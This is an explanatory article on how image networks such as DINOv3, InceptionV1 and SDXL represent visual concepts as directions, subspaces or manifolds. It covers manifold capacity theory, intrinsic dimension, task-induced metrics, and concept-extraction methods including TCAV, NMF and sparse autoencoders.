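# The geometry of visual concepts in neural networks: directions, regions and manifolds, and how their shape is measured

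## How an image network represents what it sees

The geometry of visual concepts is a subject within interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent. An image network turns a picture, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers, all of which researchers can read. Its later layers or other programs use these numbers to produce a label, a depth map, a caption or a new picture. Thomas Fel, who led two of the main studies of the subject, told the Harvard Gazette in *‘A beautiful puzzle’* that he thinks of such a model as "a glass box" whose weights and geometry are in plain view, though nobody yet knows what they mean.

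Most methods for interpreting a network's activations assume that each visual property, such as fur or shadow, corresponds to a single direction in activation space. Researchers argued in 2025 and 2026 that many properties instead occupy bounded regions or curved surfaces with their own coordinates. Distinguishing these accounts requires some terms, mostly from elementary geometry.

### A picture as a cloud of points

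An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for an image or part of one. DINOv3, a Meta model that Siméoni, Vo and colleagues describe in *DINOv3* (2025), is a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts an image into equal squares, or patches, and keeps one vector, called a patch token, for each. In the "base" size, ViT-B, each patch measures 16 by 16 pixels and each patch token has 768 entries, according to *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026), which uses DINOv3 as an image encoder. An image of 256 by 256 pixels yields 256 patch tokens, plus a few tokens tied to no particular patch, which researchers usually discard when they study local content.

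Just as three numbers fix a point in a room, 768 numbers fix a point in a 768-dimensional space. Nobody can picture such a space, but lengths, angles, straight lines and planes work as they do in three dimensions, so small examples carry over. One difference is that a space this large has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours also happens to consist of 768 numbers, so the token is the same size as the patch it replaces, but their contents differ. In each layer, a step called self-attention adds to every token a weighted average of information from the other tokens, and a second step then transforms each token separately. By the last layer, the token for a patch of brown fur also reflects the rest of the picture, and it can differ depending on whether the fur belongs to a rabbit or a coat.

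Many pictures together give a cloud of such points. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of DINOv3's predecessor, used 1.4 million photographs at 261 tokens each, or roughly 365 million points. Claims about the geometry of concepts describe the shape of a cloud like this one and the simpler pieces that could make it up.

### The networks in the experiments

Four kinds of model recur in this research, and they differ in their training objectives. The oldest is InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It is a convolutional classifier in which 22 layers of small filters slide over the picture, and the last layer picks one of the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet challenge. One early module outputs a 28 by 28 grid with 480 numbers at each position, so its activations are also points in a space,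 even though the model has no patch tokens.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without labels, an approach called self-supervision. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with about a billion parameters, then trained smaller networks to imitate it. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni and colleagues scaled the method to 6.7 billion parameters and a training set whose largest part was 1,689 million pictures, selected from some 17 billion public Instagram images. One part of the training objective concerns the image as a whole, and another requires the network to reconstruct the representations of individual patches. DINOv3 adds a term that compares the dot products between all the patch tokens of an image with those from an earlier version of the network, and penalises the difference. The distances between patches in DINOv3 are therefore partly a result of training for them, which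 matters when interpreting the smoothness of its activations.

SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) is a diffusion model that generates pictures from text. It starts from noise and uses a 2.6-billion-parameter network to remove a little of the noise at a time, working on a compressed version of the picture. A researcher can change the network's activations halfway through and see the resulting picture.

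Vision-language models connect pictures with text. CLIP-type models train an image encoder and a text encoder together so that the representations of a picture and its caption are close to each other. Siméoni and colleagues mention successors trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. SDXL uses two text encoders from the CLIP family. Other vision-language models pass image tokens to a language model, which can then answer questions about the picture.

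### Directions, surfaces and sums

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) opens with the question "What is the geometry of a visual percept?" A percept here is the pattern of activations that a network produces in response to an image. The term does not imply that the network experiences anything. A concept is a property of images that a network represents and a person can name or recognise, such as fur, shadow, or the orientation of a curve. The percept of a rabbit on a lawn involves many concepts at once.

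The simplest geometric object that could represent a concept is a direction, given by an arrow of length 1 from the origin. The dot product of an activation with this arrow measures how much of the concept is present. In the plane, for example, the arrow pointing north-east is about (0.71, 0.71), and its dot product with the activation (3, 1) is about 2.8. If a concept is a direction, the activation contains no information about the concept beyond this number. A direction for fur can therefore represent the amount of fur, but other directions must represent the differences between kinds of fur.

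A concept can also be represented by a subspace with more than one dimension. A subspace contains every point you can reach by adding multiples of a given set of vectors. For example, two vectors that don't lie along the same line give a flat plane through the origin. A contribution within that plane has both a length and an angle, so its length can represent how much of something is present and its angle can represent which variety it is.

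A manifold is a smooth curved set that looks flat up close, such as a circle or the surface of a ball. Hue could plausibly form a circle, since it runs from red through green and blue back to red. Two numbers describe a manifold's size. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its span is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 and span 2. The seam of a tennis ball is also a closed curve with intrinsic dimension 1, but its span is 3 because it does not fit in a plane.

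In a space of 768 dimensions, the gap between a concept's intrinsic dimension and its span can be much larger, since a curve described by a single coordinate might span hundreds of dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* assumes that visual concepts have a small span, which is a stronger assumption than a small intrinsic dimension. The reason given is that concepts active at the same time interfere if their subspaces overlap, and 768 dimensions can hold 256 concepts without overlap if each spans three dimensions, but only 48 if each spans sixteen. Training should therefore favour small spans, though this has to be checked by measuring them.

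A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A filled disc is convex, but a circle is not, because the segment between two opposite points passes through the empty middle. The midpoint between two examples of a convex concept is therefore another example of it, while the midpoint between two points of a circular concept may be something the network never produces.

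A single patch usually shows several things, so the geometry also needs a way to combine sets. The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every point that one gets by adding a point of one to a point of the other. Two segments at an angle give a filled parallelogram. A circle flat on the floor and an upright segment give the wall of a cylinder. *Into the Rabbit Hull* offers the case of a token on a rabbit, whose activation might be the sum of a contribution for the kind of animal, one for the position in the frame and one for the depth in the scene. *Structuring Sparsity* writes the general form as

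x = Σ mᵢ, summed over i in S,

where x is the activation, S is the small set of concepts active in it, and mᵢ is a point on the manifold of concept i. Its authors call this a hypothesised model and do not claim that real activations satisfy it exactly. They also point out why it makes the work hard. A researcher who collects activations sees the cylinder, and the standard methods for finding manifolds in data return the cylinder, whereas the concepts are the circle and the segment.

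### The rabbit's ear

The disagreement is easiest to see in the opening figure of *Structuring Sparsity*, which shows a rabbit analysed in two ways. One version uses a sparse autoencoder, the most common tool for splitting activations into single directions. One direction is active on the ears and another on the face, and a darker red marks a stronger response. The other version uses a block-sparse featurizer, which gives each concept a small group of directions. Again, one group is active on the ears and another on the face, but here colour marks the position within the group, and the nose and eyes have different colours.

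An image network might represent "ear" as a single direction or as a region. If "ear" is a direction, the contributions from the tip and the base of an ear lie on one line through the origin and can differ only in length, which indicates how much ear is present. Any other difference between tip and base belongs to other concepts. If "ear" is a region, different positions in it stand for different parts of the ear, so the same concept encodes both whether an ear is present and which part it is.

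We cannot settle this from the picture alone. A method that has several directions for each concept will find some variation to colour, even in pure noise. The colours here are orderly, with neighbouring patches alike and the nose distinct from the eyes, which suggests that the variation is more than noise. But the same order could arise if the method had merged a few separate concepts (nose, eye, cheek) that occur together. Stronger evidence has to come from cases where the right answer is known beforehand, or from interventions.

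Neuroscientists faced a similar choice in describing cells in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to an edge of one orientation at one place, so it measures the image along a single direction. A complex cell also prefers one orientation, but it tolerates shifts in the edge's position. The energy model, from the 1980s, explains this tolerance with a few filters that share an orientation but differ in phase, which is where their light and dark bands fall. Two such filters a quarter of a cycle apart give r cos φ and r sin φ, where r is the strength of the pattern and φ is its phase. Their squares sum to r², so the model cell responds to the length of the image's projection onto a two-dimensional subspace, whatever its angle within that subspace.

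As Fel and colleagues note in *Structuring Sparsity*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer's independent subspace analysis (2000) learned such subspaces from natural images. Block-sparse featurizers group directions in a similar way but keep the coordinate that a complex cell discards. A second precedent is the population code, in which many cells with overlapping preferences together represent one continuous quantity. People can judge the alignment of two lines more finely than the spacing of receptors in the eye would seem to allow, and the graded activity of a population explains this precision, which no single cell could account for. These precedents make it reasonable to guess that DINOv3 contains subspaces, but testing that guess requires measurements on DINOv3 itself.

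### Shape, description and use

Much of the argument over arrows and regions runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One can study the shape of a network's activations without choosing a list of concepts. *Into the Rabbit Hull* does so for single images in DINOv2. Within an image, the patch tokens lie on a connected, low-dimensional set, even without the component that encodes each patch's position. This positional component takes up many dimensions in early layers, but by the final layers it has shrunk to a two-dimensional plane, much like horizontal and vertical coordinates.

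The most useful decomposition depends on the purpose. One can describe a circle as a plane with an angle in it, or as a dozen directions, each covering a short arc. Both descriptions can be accurate to within any tolerance, given enough directions. Researchers choose the one that is shorter or easier for people to read, and a description that works well does not prove that the network contains its parts.

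A network may use only part of the shape that its activations form. Suppose the activations for edges of different orientations lie on a perfect circle, and the next layer only has to separate upright edges from the rest. That layer may well use a single direction and ignore everything else about the circle. Observing the activations would never reveal this, so one has to change them and measure the effect downstream.

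Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay of May 2026, calls the evidence for curved structure in neural networks "abundant and undeniable". That may be fair as a claim about shape, given the essay's many examples from language, image and genomic models. But the claim doesn't establish that curved concepts are the best description for every purpose, or that later layers follow the curve. The essay distinguishes representation, computation and behaviour, and acknowledges that "linear" has several reasonable meanings, some of which allow curves. For example, two dot products recover the coordinates of a point on a circle in a plane, which is linear enough for many purposes, even though no single direction can represent the whole circle.

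A single direction is not enough to monitor or delete a concept that occupies a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and a monitor raises an alarm when the dot product with one unit direction in its plane exceeds 0.5, the alarm covers only the points within 60 degrees of that direction, a third of the circle. Removing that direction doesn't fully delete the concept either, because the other coordinate of the plane remains and later layers can still use it.

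Another difficulty is that changing a concept's value by moving an activation in a straight line can fail, as Goodfire showed in a small demonstration. The company trained a model to predict the next frame of a simulated car in a valley, and found that the activations for different positions of the car lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the predicted car travelled smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, as the single-direction account suggests doing, the predicted frames became garbled on the way, and on some routes the line crossed the curve at another point and the car jumped there. This is a toy network with one variable of interest, trained on a simulation, and an image model with thousands of overlapping concepts may behave differently.

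## The shape of all the responses to one object

When a dog is photographed from many angles, a network produces a slightly different activation for each picture. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, define the dog's object manifold as the set of responses to every possible picture of it. Their theory applies to brain cells as well as artificial networks. In practice, researchers approximate the manifold with a sample of images, often from a whole class, so "one object" can mean dogs in general.

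An object manifold differs from a concept manifold, which contains the contributions that one concept makes to activations as its value varies. On the dog's object manifold, the dog stays fixed while its pose and size, the lighting and the background vary. Each point is a complete activation x, which anyone with pictures and the network can collect. On the concept manifold for pose, only pose varies, and each point is the part of an activation that pose accounts for, whether the picture shows a dog, a cup or a lorry. That part is a single term mᵢ in the sum x = Σ mᵢ. Nobody can observe mᵢ directly, so obtaining it requires some method of splitting x.

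A network that only had to name objects would do best to shrink each object manifold to a point, but it would then lose the dog's pose, which is part of the variation within the manifold. The measures below were designed with naming in mind, so a good score can mean that the network has discarded information about other concepts.

### How many objects a flat boundary can separate

The last step of a classifier usually takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and checks whether it exceeds a threshold, which is equivalent to drawing a flat boundary. Manifold capacity is the largest number of object manifolds per dimension that such a boundary can separate into two groups when each manifold is assigned to a group by coin toss.

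The simplest case is an object that always produces the same activation, so that its manifold is a single point. There are 16 ways to assign four points in a plane to two groups. A line through the origin can separate 8 of them, provided that no two points lie on one line with the origin. For P points in N dimensions, a theorem by Thomas Cover gives the number of separable assignments as

2 Σ C(P−1, k), summed over k from 0 to N−1,

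where C(P−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from P−1. When P equals 2N, this is exactly half of all 2ᴾ assignments. In a plane the separable share falls gradually as the number of points grows, but in a high-dimensional space it drops abruptly from nearly all to nearly none. In the 768 dimensions of a ViT-B patch token, a flat boundary can separate more than 99.9% of the assignments of 1,400 points, but fewer than 0.01% of the assignments of 1,700. The capacity for points is therefore two per dimension, or 1,536 points in this space.

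Random groups make the test much harder than ordinary classification. A network may easily separate dogs from everything else but still fail to separate dogs and teapots from cats and lorries. Capacity describes how well the layout supports arbitrary groupings, so high accuracy on one task doesn't require high capacity.

Real manifolds have some extent, and the whole of each one must fall on the correct side. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, started with line segments, which approximate the responses to an object as its contrast changes. Let R be half the length of a segment divided by the distance of its centre from the origin. If the segments have random positions and directions, the capacity α satisfies

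1/α = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan R.

With R = 0, this gives a capacity of two points per dimension. With R = 1, it gives one segment per dimension, because the two ends of each segment are uncorrelated and so count as two random points. As the segments grow into infinite lines, capacity falls to 2/3. The boundary must then run parallel to every line, which uses up one dimension per line, and the P centres must be separable in the remaining N − P dimensions. Setting P = 2(N − P) gives P/N = 2/3. The same reasoning for infinite D-dimensional flat manifolds gives 2/(1 + 2D), which is the lower limit for bounded manifolds that span D dimensions.

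Chung and colleagues also solved the case of balls, whose size and dimension can vary separately. For 768 dimensions, their formulas give approximately the following limits:

| Shape of each manifold | Radius R | Capacity per dimension | Limit in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single point | 0 | 2 | 1,536 |
| Line segment | 1 | 1 | 768 |
| Endless line | unlimited | 2/3 | 512 |
| Ball of 100 dimensions | 0.1 | 0.52 | 400 |
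| Ball of 100 dimensions | 1 | 0.02 | 15 |

Reducing the radius of the 100-dimensional balls by a factor of ten raises the limit from 15 to about 400. Separating small, high-dimensional balls of radius R and dimension D is equivalent to separating their centres with a boundary at least R√D from each centre. Balls with four times the dimension therefore need half the radius to keep the same capacity.

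The manifolds of real images are not balls. In their 2017 paper, Chung and colleagues extended the theory to any shape by means of anchor points. Among all the boundaries that separate the manifolds correctly, one stays as far as possible from the nearest points. This boundary depends on only one point per manifold, its anchor point, which lies either on the manifold or between points of it. Replacing every manifold by its anchor point would give the same boundary. If the other manifolds or the groups change, the anchor point moves, and its average behaviour gives two numbers:

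- The manifold radius is the root-mean-square distance of the anchor point from the manifold's centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin.
- The manifold dimension measures how many directions the anchor points spread over. Formally, it is the average squared dot product between a random Gaussian vector, which stands for the influence of the other manifolds, and the unit vector from the centre to the resulting anchor point.

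For a small ball, the manifold radius and manifold dimension are the ball's own radius and dimension. When the manifold dimension exceeds about five, these two numbers are enough to predict capacity well, because the manifold behaves like a ball with that radius and dimension.

The manifold dimension can be far smaller than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. Chung and colleagues considered an ellipsoid that spans 200 dimensions, with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. While the ellipsoid is small, its manifold dimension is about 14. Once the long axes exceed about 0.3 of the centre's distance from the origin, the short axes begin to matter, and the manifold dimension rises towards 200. The manifold dimension therefore depends on the manifold's size and distance from the origin, as well as its shape.

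### Capacity and dimension from layer to layer

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and Lee, 2020) applied the theory to image classifiers with several architectures. Capacity rose through the layers, and the manifolds became smaller, lower in dimension and less correlated. Correlation matters because manifolds whose centres lie in similar directions are harder to separate (*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, 2021). These results supported an older idea from neuroscience that successive stages of vision untangle object manifolds until a simple readout can tell them apart.

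*Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) derived a capacity formula for manifolds with arbitrary correlations and applied it to a ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained without labels using SimCLR. An earlier approximation substantially overestimated capacity in this network's later layers. Such an error would exaggerate any rise in capacity with depth, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

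The measured dimension also depends on the number of images. SueYeon Chung's thesis, *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021), predicts that the manifold dimension of a sampled cloud grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. Going from 20 images per class to 400 would then double the measured dimension with no change in the network. Comparisons between layers are fair if every layer receives the same images, but comparisons between studies often aren't. The theory also assumes very many manifolds and dimensions, whereas experiments use few. *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (2023), for example, used 50 manifolds of 20 examples each, and notes that the true capacity can differ from the theoretical estimate at finite sizes.

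More recent work uses capacity to study training. A network can learn a task in a "lazy" way, leaving its internal features close to their random starting values, or in a "rich" way that reshapes them. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) varied a scale factor that controls how much the features change in two convolutional classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and measured ten object manifolds in the 512-dimensional layer just before the output. Capacity tracked the degree of feature learning in both networks. This extends the earlier results from trained networks to training itself, though only for classifiers with ten classes.

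Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set, and it differs from manifold dimension. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured it layer by layer in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. Their estimator uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions the median ratio r₂/r₁ is 2 to the power 1/d, which is 2 for a curve and about 1.41 for a surface, so d can be estimated from the observed ratios. In trained classifiers, intrinsic dimension was far below the number of units in a layer. It rose through the layers and then fell, and networks with a lower value in the last hidden layer tended to classify new images more accurately. Estimates from principal component analysis (PCA), which fits flat subspaces, did not show this pattern, which suggests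 that the activations lie on curved sets.

A manifold with low intrinsic dimension can still be hard to separate. If a one-dimensional curve winds through a hundred dimensions, a flat boundary has to avoid all its bends. Chung's thesis gives intrinsic dimension little role in the theory of linear classification. The rise in intrinsic dimension in early layers is therefore compatible with the steady gain in capacity that Cohen and colleagues found.

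### Distances that match what a network distinguishes

Intrinsic dimension depends on distances between neighbours, and manifold radius on distances from a centre. Both use straight-line distance in activation space, which weights every direction equally, but later layers may respond more strongly to some directions than to others.

Suppose the rest of a network turns an activation (x, y) into the output (0.1x, 2y). Two activations that are 10 apart along x produce outputs that are 1 apart, while two that are 1 apart along y produce outputs that are 2 apart. The second pair is therefore further apart when distance is measured at the output. Real networks are not linear, so the amount of stretching also varies across activation space.

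The Jacobian J is a matrix that describes this stretching at one point. Each entry is the rate at which one output number changes with one input number. A small step v in the input changes the output by about Jv, and the squared length of that change is vᵀJᵀJv. The matrix JᵀJ therefore defines a local measure of distance in the input space, called the pullback metric. In the example, it has 0.01 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a small step along y moves the output 20 times as far as an equal step along x, or 400 times in squared distance.

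Two recent studies used this metric in different spaces. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, applied it to the image itself to find which small pixel changes a network is sensitive to. They did this because many networks score similarly on the usual comparisons of overall geometry, even though they may respond differently to small changes.

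For each photograph, Feather and colleagues search for the two distortions on which the networks disagree most. They compute each network's sensitivity to both distortions, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two sensitivities, and choose the pair that maximises the variance of this logarithm across networks. The ratio cancels differences in overall scale between networks. The method yields two distortions however many models are compared, whereas an earlier method needed two per model, so people have fewer distortions to judge for visibility. In a test with four simple models of early vision, random distortions hardly separated the models, but the optimised pair did.

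They then compared several layers of AlexNet and ResNet50, two convolutional classifiers, on 100 photographs from ImageNet. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast areas, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth areas such as plain backgrounds. The difference reappeared in three newly trained copies of each network. Blurring either the foreground or the background showed that fine detail mattered, not whether an area belonged to the main object.

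Training networks to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause errors, affected this local geometry, but training them on pictures with altered textures had little effect. Feather and colleagues added versions of both networks trained on the altered textures, which is meant to make networks rely more on shape. The distortions still separated AlexNet from ResNet50, regardless of training. When they instead added adversarially trained versions, the distortions separated the two kinds of training. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to noise without visible structure, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour and to shading around edges.

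Two networks can thus look alike on global measures and still differ in which small changes they distinguish. The comparison is strictly valid only for infinitesimal changes, and a strongly nonlinear network may behave differently over larger ones. It also assumes Gaussian noise of equal strength in every output number, so the choice of output units affects the result. The comparison with human vision was made by eye, without a controlled experiment.

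Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, applied the same kind of metric to activations inside vision transformers. They measured which changes to an activation affect a particular task's output, such as a depth map. In their networks, one image gives 257 tokens of 768 numbers each, or about 200,000 numbers, so the full matrix JᵀJ would have some 40 billion entries. They estimated its strongest directions from products of J with chosen vectors, without storing the matrix.

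On 50 images, the 20 strongest directions accounted for about 96% of the total squared sensitivity in a depth model, Depth Anything V2, at both layers reported. For DINOv2's class token, a single vector that summarises the image, the share was 58% when measured at layer 2 and 33% at layer 10. The depth directions were spread almost evenly over the image's tokens, while the class-token directions were concentrated on a few. The choice of output explains part of the contrast. Reproducing all 768 numbers of the class token is more demanding than picking a label, so it is unsurprising that many directions matter.

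Bond and colleagues compared the distances in an image-retrieval test. They ranked photographs by how close their DINOv2 activations were to those of a query image, and compared the ranking with one based on the predicted depth maps. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.223 for straight-line distance, 0.206 for cosine similarity (which compares only the directions of vectors) and 0.783 for a learned task-induced distance. On indoor photographs from a different dataset, the values were 0.266, 0.338 and 0.457, in the same order.

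The test shows that DINOv2's activations contain information about depth that ordinary distances obscure. It is weaker evidence for the Jacobian itself, because Bond and colleagues trained their distance to reproduce differences between depth maps, while the two ordinary distances were not trained for the task. Their distance is also an approximation. A true distance under a varying metric is measured along the shortest path between two points, but finding that path in 200,000 dimensions takes too much computation, so they used the metric at the two ends of a straight line.

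The paper's experiments on removing tokens had more mixed results. When half of the patch tokens were removed using a score derived from the metric, depth error rose by 3.08, against 4.09 for a standard score based on cosine similarity. This is the 25% improvement that the paper reports. But removing tokens at random raised the error by 3.29, a difference from 3.08 that is within the variation between runs, and random removal did better when only 5% of the tokens were removed. The metric had a clear advantage for the class token, which changed by 2.09 on the paper's scale with half of the tokens removed, against 3.44 for random removal. The metric's value evidently depends on the task, as its definition suggests.

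A different correction replaces flat space with a curved one throughout. *A Geometric Framework for Testing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Structure* (Chen, Stier and colleagues, 2026) tried this on brain scans of people looking at objects. Hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from a centre, fitted the distances between responses with less error than flat space in nearly all brain regions. Both spaces reproduced the order of the distances about equally well, so flat space may be good enough for judging which objects are most alike, at least in the brain.

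### What the joint cloud cannot reveal

Capacity, intrinsic dimension and local metrics all describe whole activations, which sum the contributions of many concepts. Different sets of concepts can produce the same measurements.

Capacity cannot even distinguish a circle from a filled disc. Any flat boundary with the whole circle on one side also has the disc inside it on that side, so the two shapes have the same capacity, radius and manifold dimension. If a dog's orientation formed a ring in activation space, these measures would not reveal the hole in the middle. Intrinsic dimension would distinguish the two shapes, since it is 1 for a circle and 2 for a disc, but it cannot distinguish between different sums of concepts. An object manifold with intrinsic dimension 4 could be the sum of four concepts with one coordinate each, or of two concepts with two coordinates each, such as position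 in the frame and direction of the light.

Local metrics don't resolve this either. The top eigenvectors of JᵀJ are the directions to which the output is most sensitive, but they are perpendicular by construction, and concept directions need not be. If two concepts affect a depth map equally strongly, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane they span describes the sensitivity equally well, including pairs that mix the two concepts.

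Varying one property across many objects gives more information. In *Emergent Geometry in Neural Representations of the Visual World*, Storan, Karantzas and colleagues (2024) used a computer model of neurons in V4, an area of the primate visual cortex. They showed the model rotating objects and textures, and trained a linear decoder to read the orientation of one texture. The decoder also worked on textures it had not been trained on, which suggests that orientation makes a similar contribution whatever the texture. Image-recognition networks had similar geometry. A single object manifold could not have shown this, because the evidence is what several manifolds have in common. But Storan and colleagues knew in advance which property to vary, and could generate pictures in which only orientation changed. Ordinary photographs vary in thousands of ways at once, and most of the concepts a network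 uses to represent them have no agreed name.

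## Concepts as single neurons and single directions

If each number in an activation measured one concept, researchers could find the concepts without a special method, by looking at the pictures that raise each number most. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from several other units and outputs one number. In InceptionV1, each number at a grid position is the output of one neuron, so each neuron is one axis of the activation space.

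In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that individual neurons and even individual weights deserve serious study. In InceptionV1, they found a circle detector that the network builds from curves and a dog-head detector built from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. This approach suited some neurons well, including the curve neurons, which *Curve Detectors* describes as having no meaningful secondary function, but it did not suit others at all.

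### A neuron for cats and cars

The best-known neuron that doesn't match a single concept is 4e:55, in a late module of InceptionV1. It takes high values for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A high value doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat or a car, so the neuron can't measure either.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network that needs more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept its own direction, without matching each direction to a single neuron. Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example, if the directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each neuron's activity then depends on more than one concept. When only one concept is present, with strength 1, the dot product with its own direction is 1 and the other two are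 −0.5, so setting negative values to zero recovers the concept exactly. When two are present at that strength, the dot product for each is only 0.5. When all three are present, they cancel to zero, so the arrangement works only if few concepts occur together.

Under the superposition hypothesis, each concept still has a single direction, but that direction need not align with any one neuron's axis. Researchers then have to find the directions, either by starting from concepts that people have named or by using an algorithm to generate candidates.

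### From labelled pictures to a direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) started from named concepts in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Suppose one wants to know whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
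2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, which gives a flat boundary between them.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to this boundary that points to the striped side, and scale it to length 1. This normal vector v is the concept activation vector.
5. For each zebra picture, compute how fast the network's zebra score rises as the activation moves along v. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(x) · v, where h is the function by which the remaining layers turn the activation x into the zebra score.

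The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8.

The derivative must be computed separately for each picture because h is not linear. For example, if the activation is (a, b), the class score is 3a − b², and v = (0.6, 0.8), then the gradient is (3, −2b). The concept raises the score at b = 1, where the directional derivative is 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, but lowers it at b = 2, where the derivative is 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4. The TCAV score depends only on the signs of these derivatives, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can score as high as one with a large effect.

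Any two sets of pictures yield a normal vector, even two sets drawn at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and tested whether the resulting scores differed from 0.5. They also checked the method on networks trained on photographs with class names printed on them, varying how often the printed name was wrong. A network can rely on the caption if captions are reliable, but has to use the object if they are not. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed which of the two each network relied on, and the TCAV scores agreed.

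Even when a concept is perfectly linear, "the direction of the concept" can mean two different things. It can be the classifier's normal vector, which is good for detecting the concept, or the direction in which the concept changes the activation. Suppose stripes add (1, 1) to an activation, while brightness, which is unrelated to stripes, causes large variation in the second coordinate. A good classifier will rely mostly on the first coordinate, so its normal vector will point close to (1, 0), and adding that vector to an activation is not the same as adding stripes.

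### Letting an algorithm propose the concepts

TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Beattie and colleagues, 2025) calls such testing "confirmation" and contrasts it with "discovery", which means finding patterns that nobody specified beforehand.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) presented ACE, an early step towards discovering concepts. ACE cuts the pictures of one class into segments at several scales, enlarges each segment to full picture size, and groups segments whose activations lie close together. A group might contain wheels or pieces of road. TCAV then uses each group in place of labelled examples. Stevens and colleagues class ACE with TCAV as a test of ideas that the investigator defines. This seems a little unfair, since the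 investigator chooses the class of pictures but not the concepts.

ACE assigns each segment to one group, although the activation for a segment showing a wheel on a wet road presumably reflects both the wheel and the road. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations* (ICE; Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2021) allowed for such mixtures by using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few learned vectors, with no negative weights. The difference between this sum and the original activation measures how much the explanation leaves out.

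CRAFT, by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), applies the same factorisation to random crops of pictures. If a concept found in a late layer seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the crops that contain it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the parts may still be separate. To measure each concept's importance, it randomly masks the concepts' weights and computes how much of the variation in the class score each concept accounts for. TCAV, by contrast, tests only the effect of an infinitesimal step along the concept.

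Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) pointed out, in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, that these methods all solve versions of one problem, dictionary learning. Put the activations of N patches into a matrix A with N rows. The task is to find a dictionary D, whose rows are the learned vectors or atoms, and a matrix U, whose rows say how much of each atom every patch contains, so that

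‖A − UD‖²

is as small as possible. The methods differ in the constraints they put on U and D, and each constraint implies a different geometry:

| Method | Constraint | What it can rebuild exactly |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering, as in ACE | Each patch uses one atom, with weight 1 | Isolated points |
| Principal component analysis | Atoms are perpendicular, weights can have either sign | One flat subspace |
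| NMF, as in ICE and CRAFT | Weights and atoms have no negative entries | One cone with its tip at the origin |
| Sparse autoencoder | Weights are not negative, and most are zero | Many cones of low dimension |

Writing an activation as a sum of concept directions also gives a measure of each concept's importance. In the last layer before the output, a class score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, w · x. If x = Σ uᵢdᵢ, the score equals Σ uᵢ(w · dᵢ), so deleting concept i lowers the score by its contribution, uᵢ(w · dᵢ). TCAV's derivative along dᵢ is only w · dᵢ, which does not depend on how much of the concept the picture contains. The choice between these measures matters more in earlier layers, where the score depends nonlinearly on the concepts.

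### The sparse autoencoder

NMF works only on activations without negative entries. InceptionV1's activations satisfy this condition because its layers set negative values to zero, but a vision transformer's patch tokens have entries of both signs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no such restriction, and it can learn from far more data because it computes the weights with a small network instead of solving for them anew. For a patch token x with d entries and a dictionary of n atoms, the version that Stevens and colleagues use computes

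f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

and learns its parameters by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

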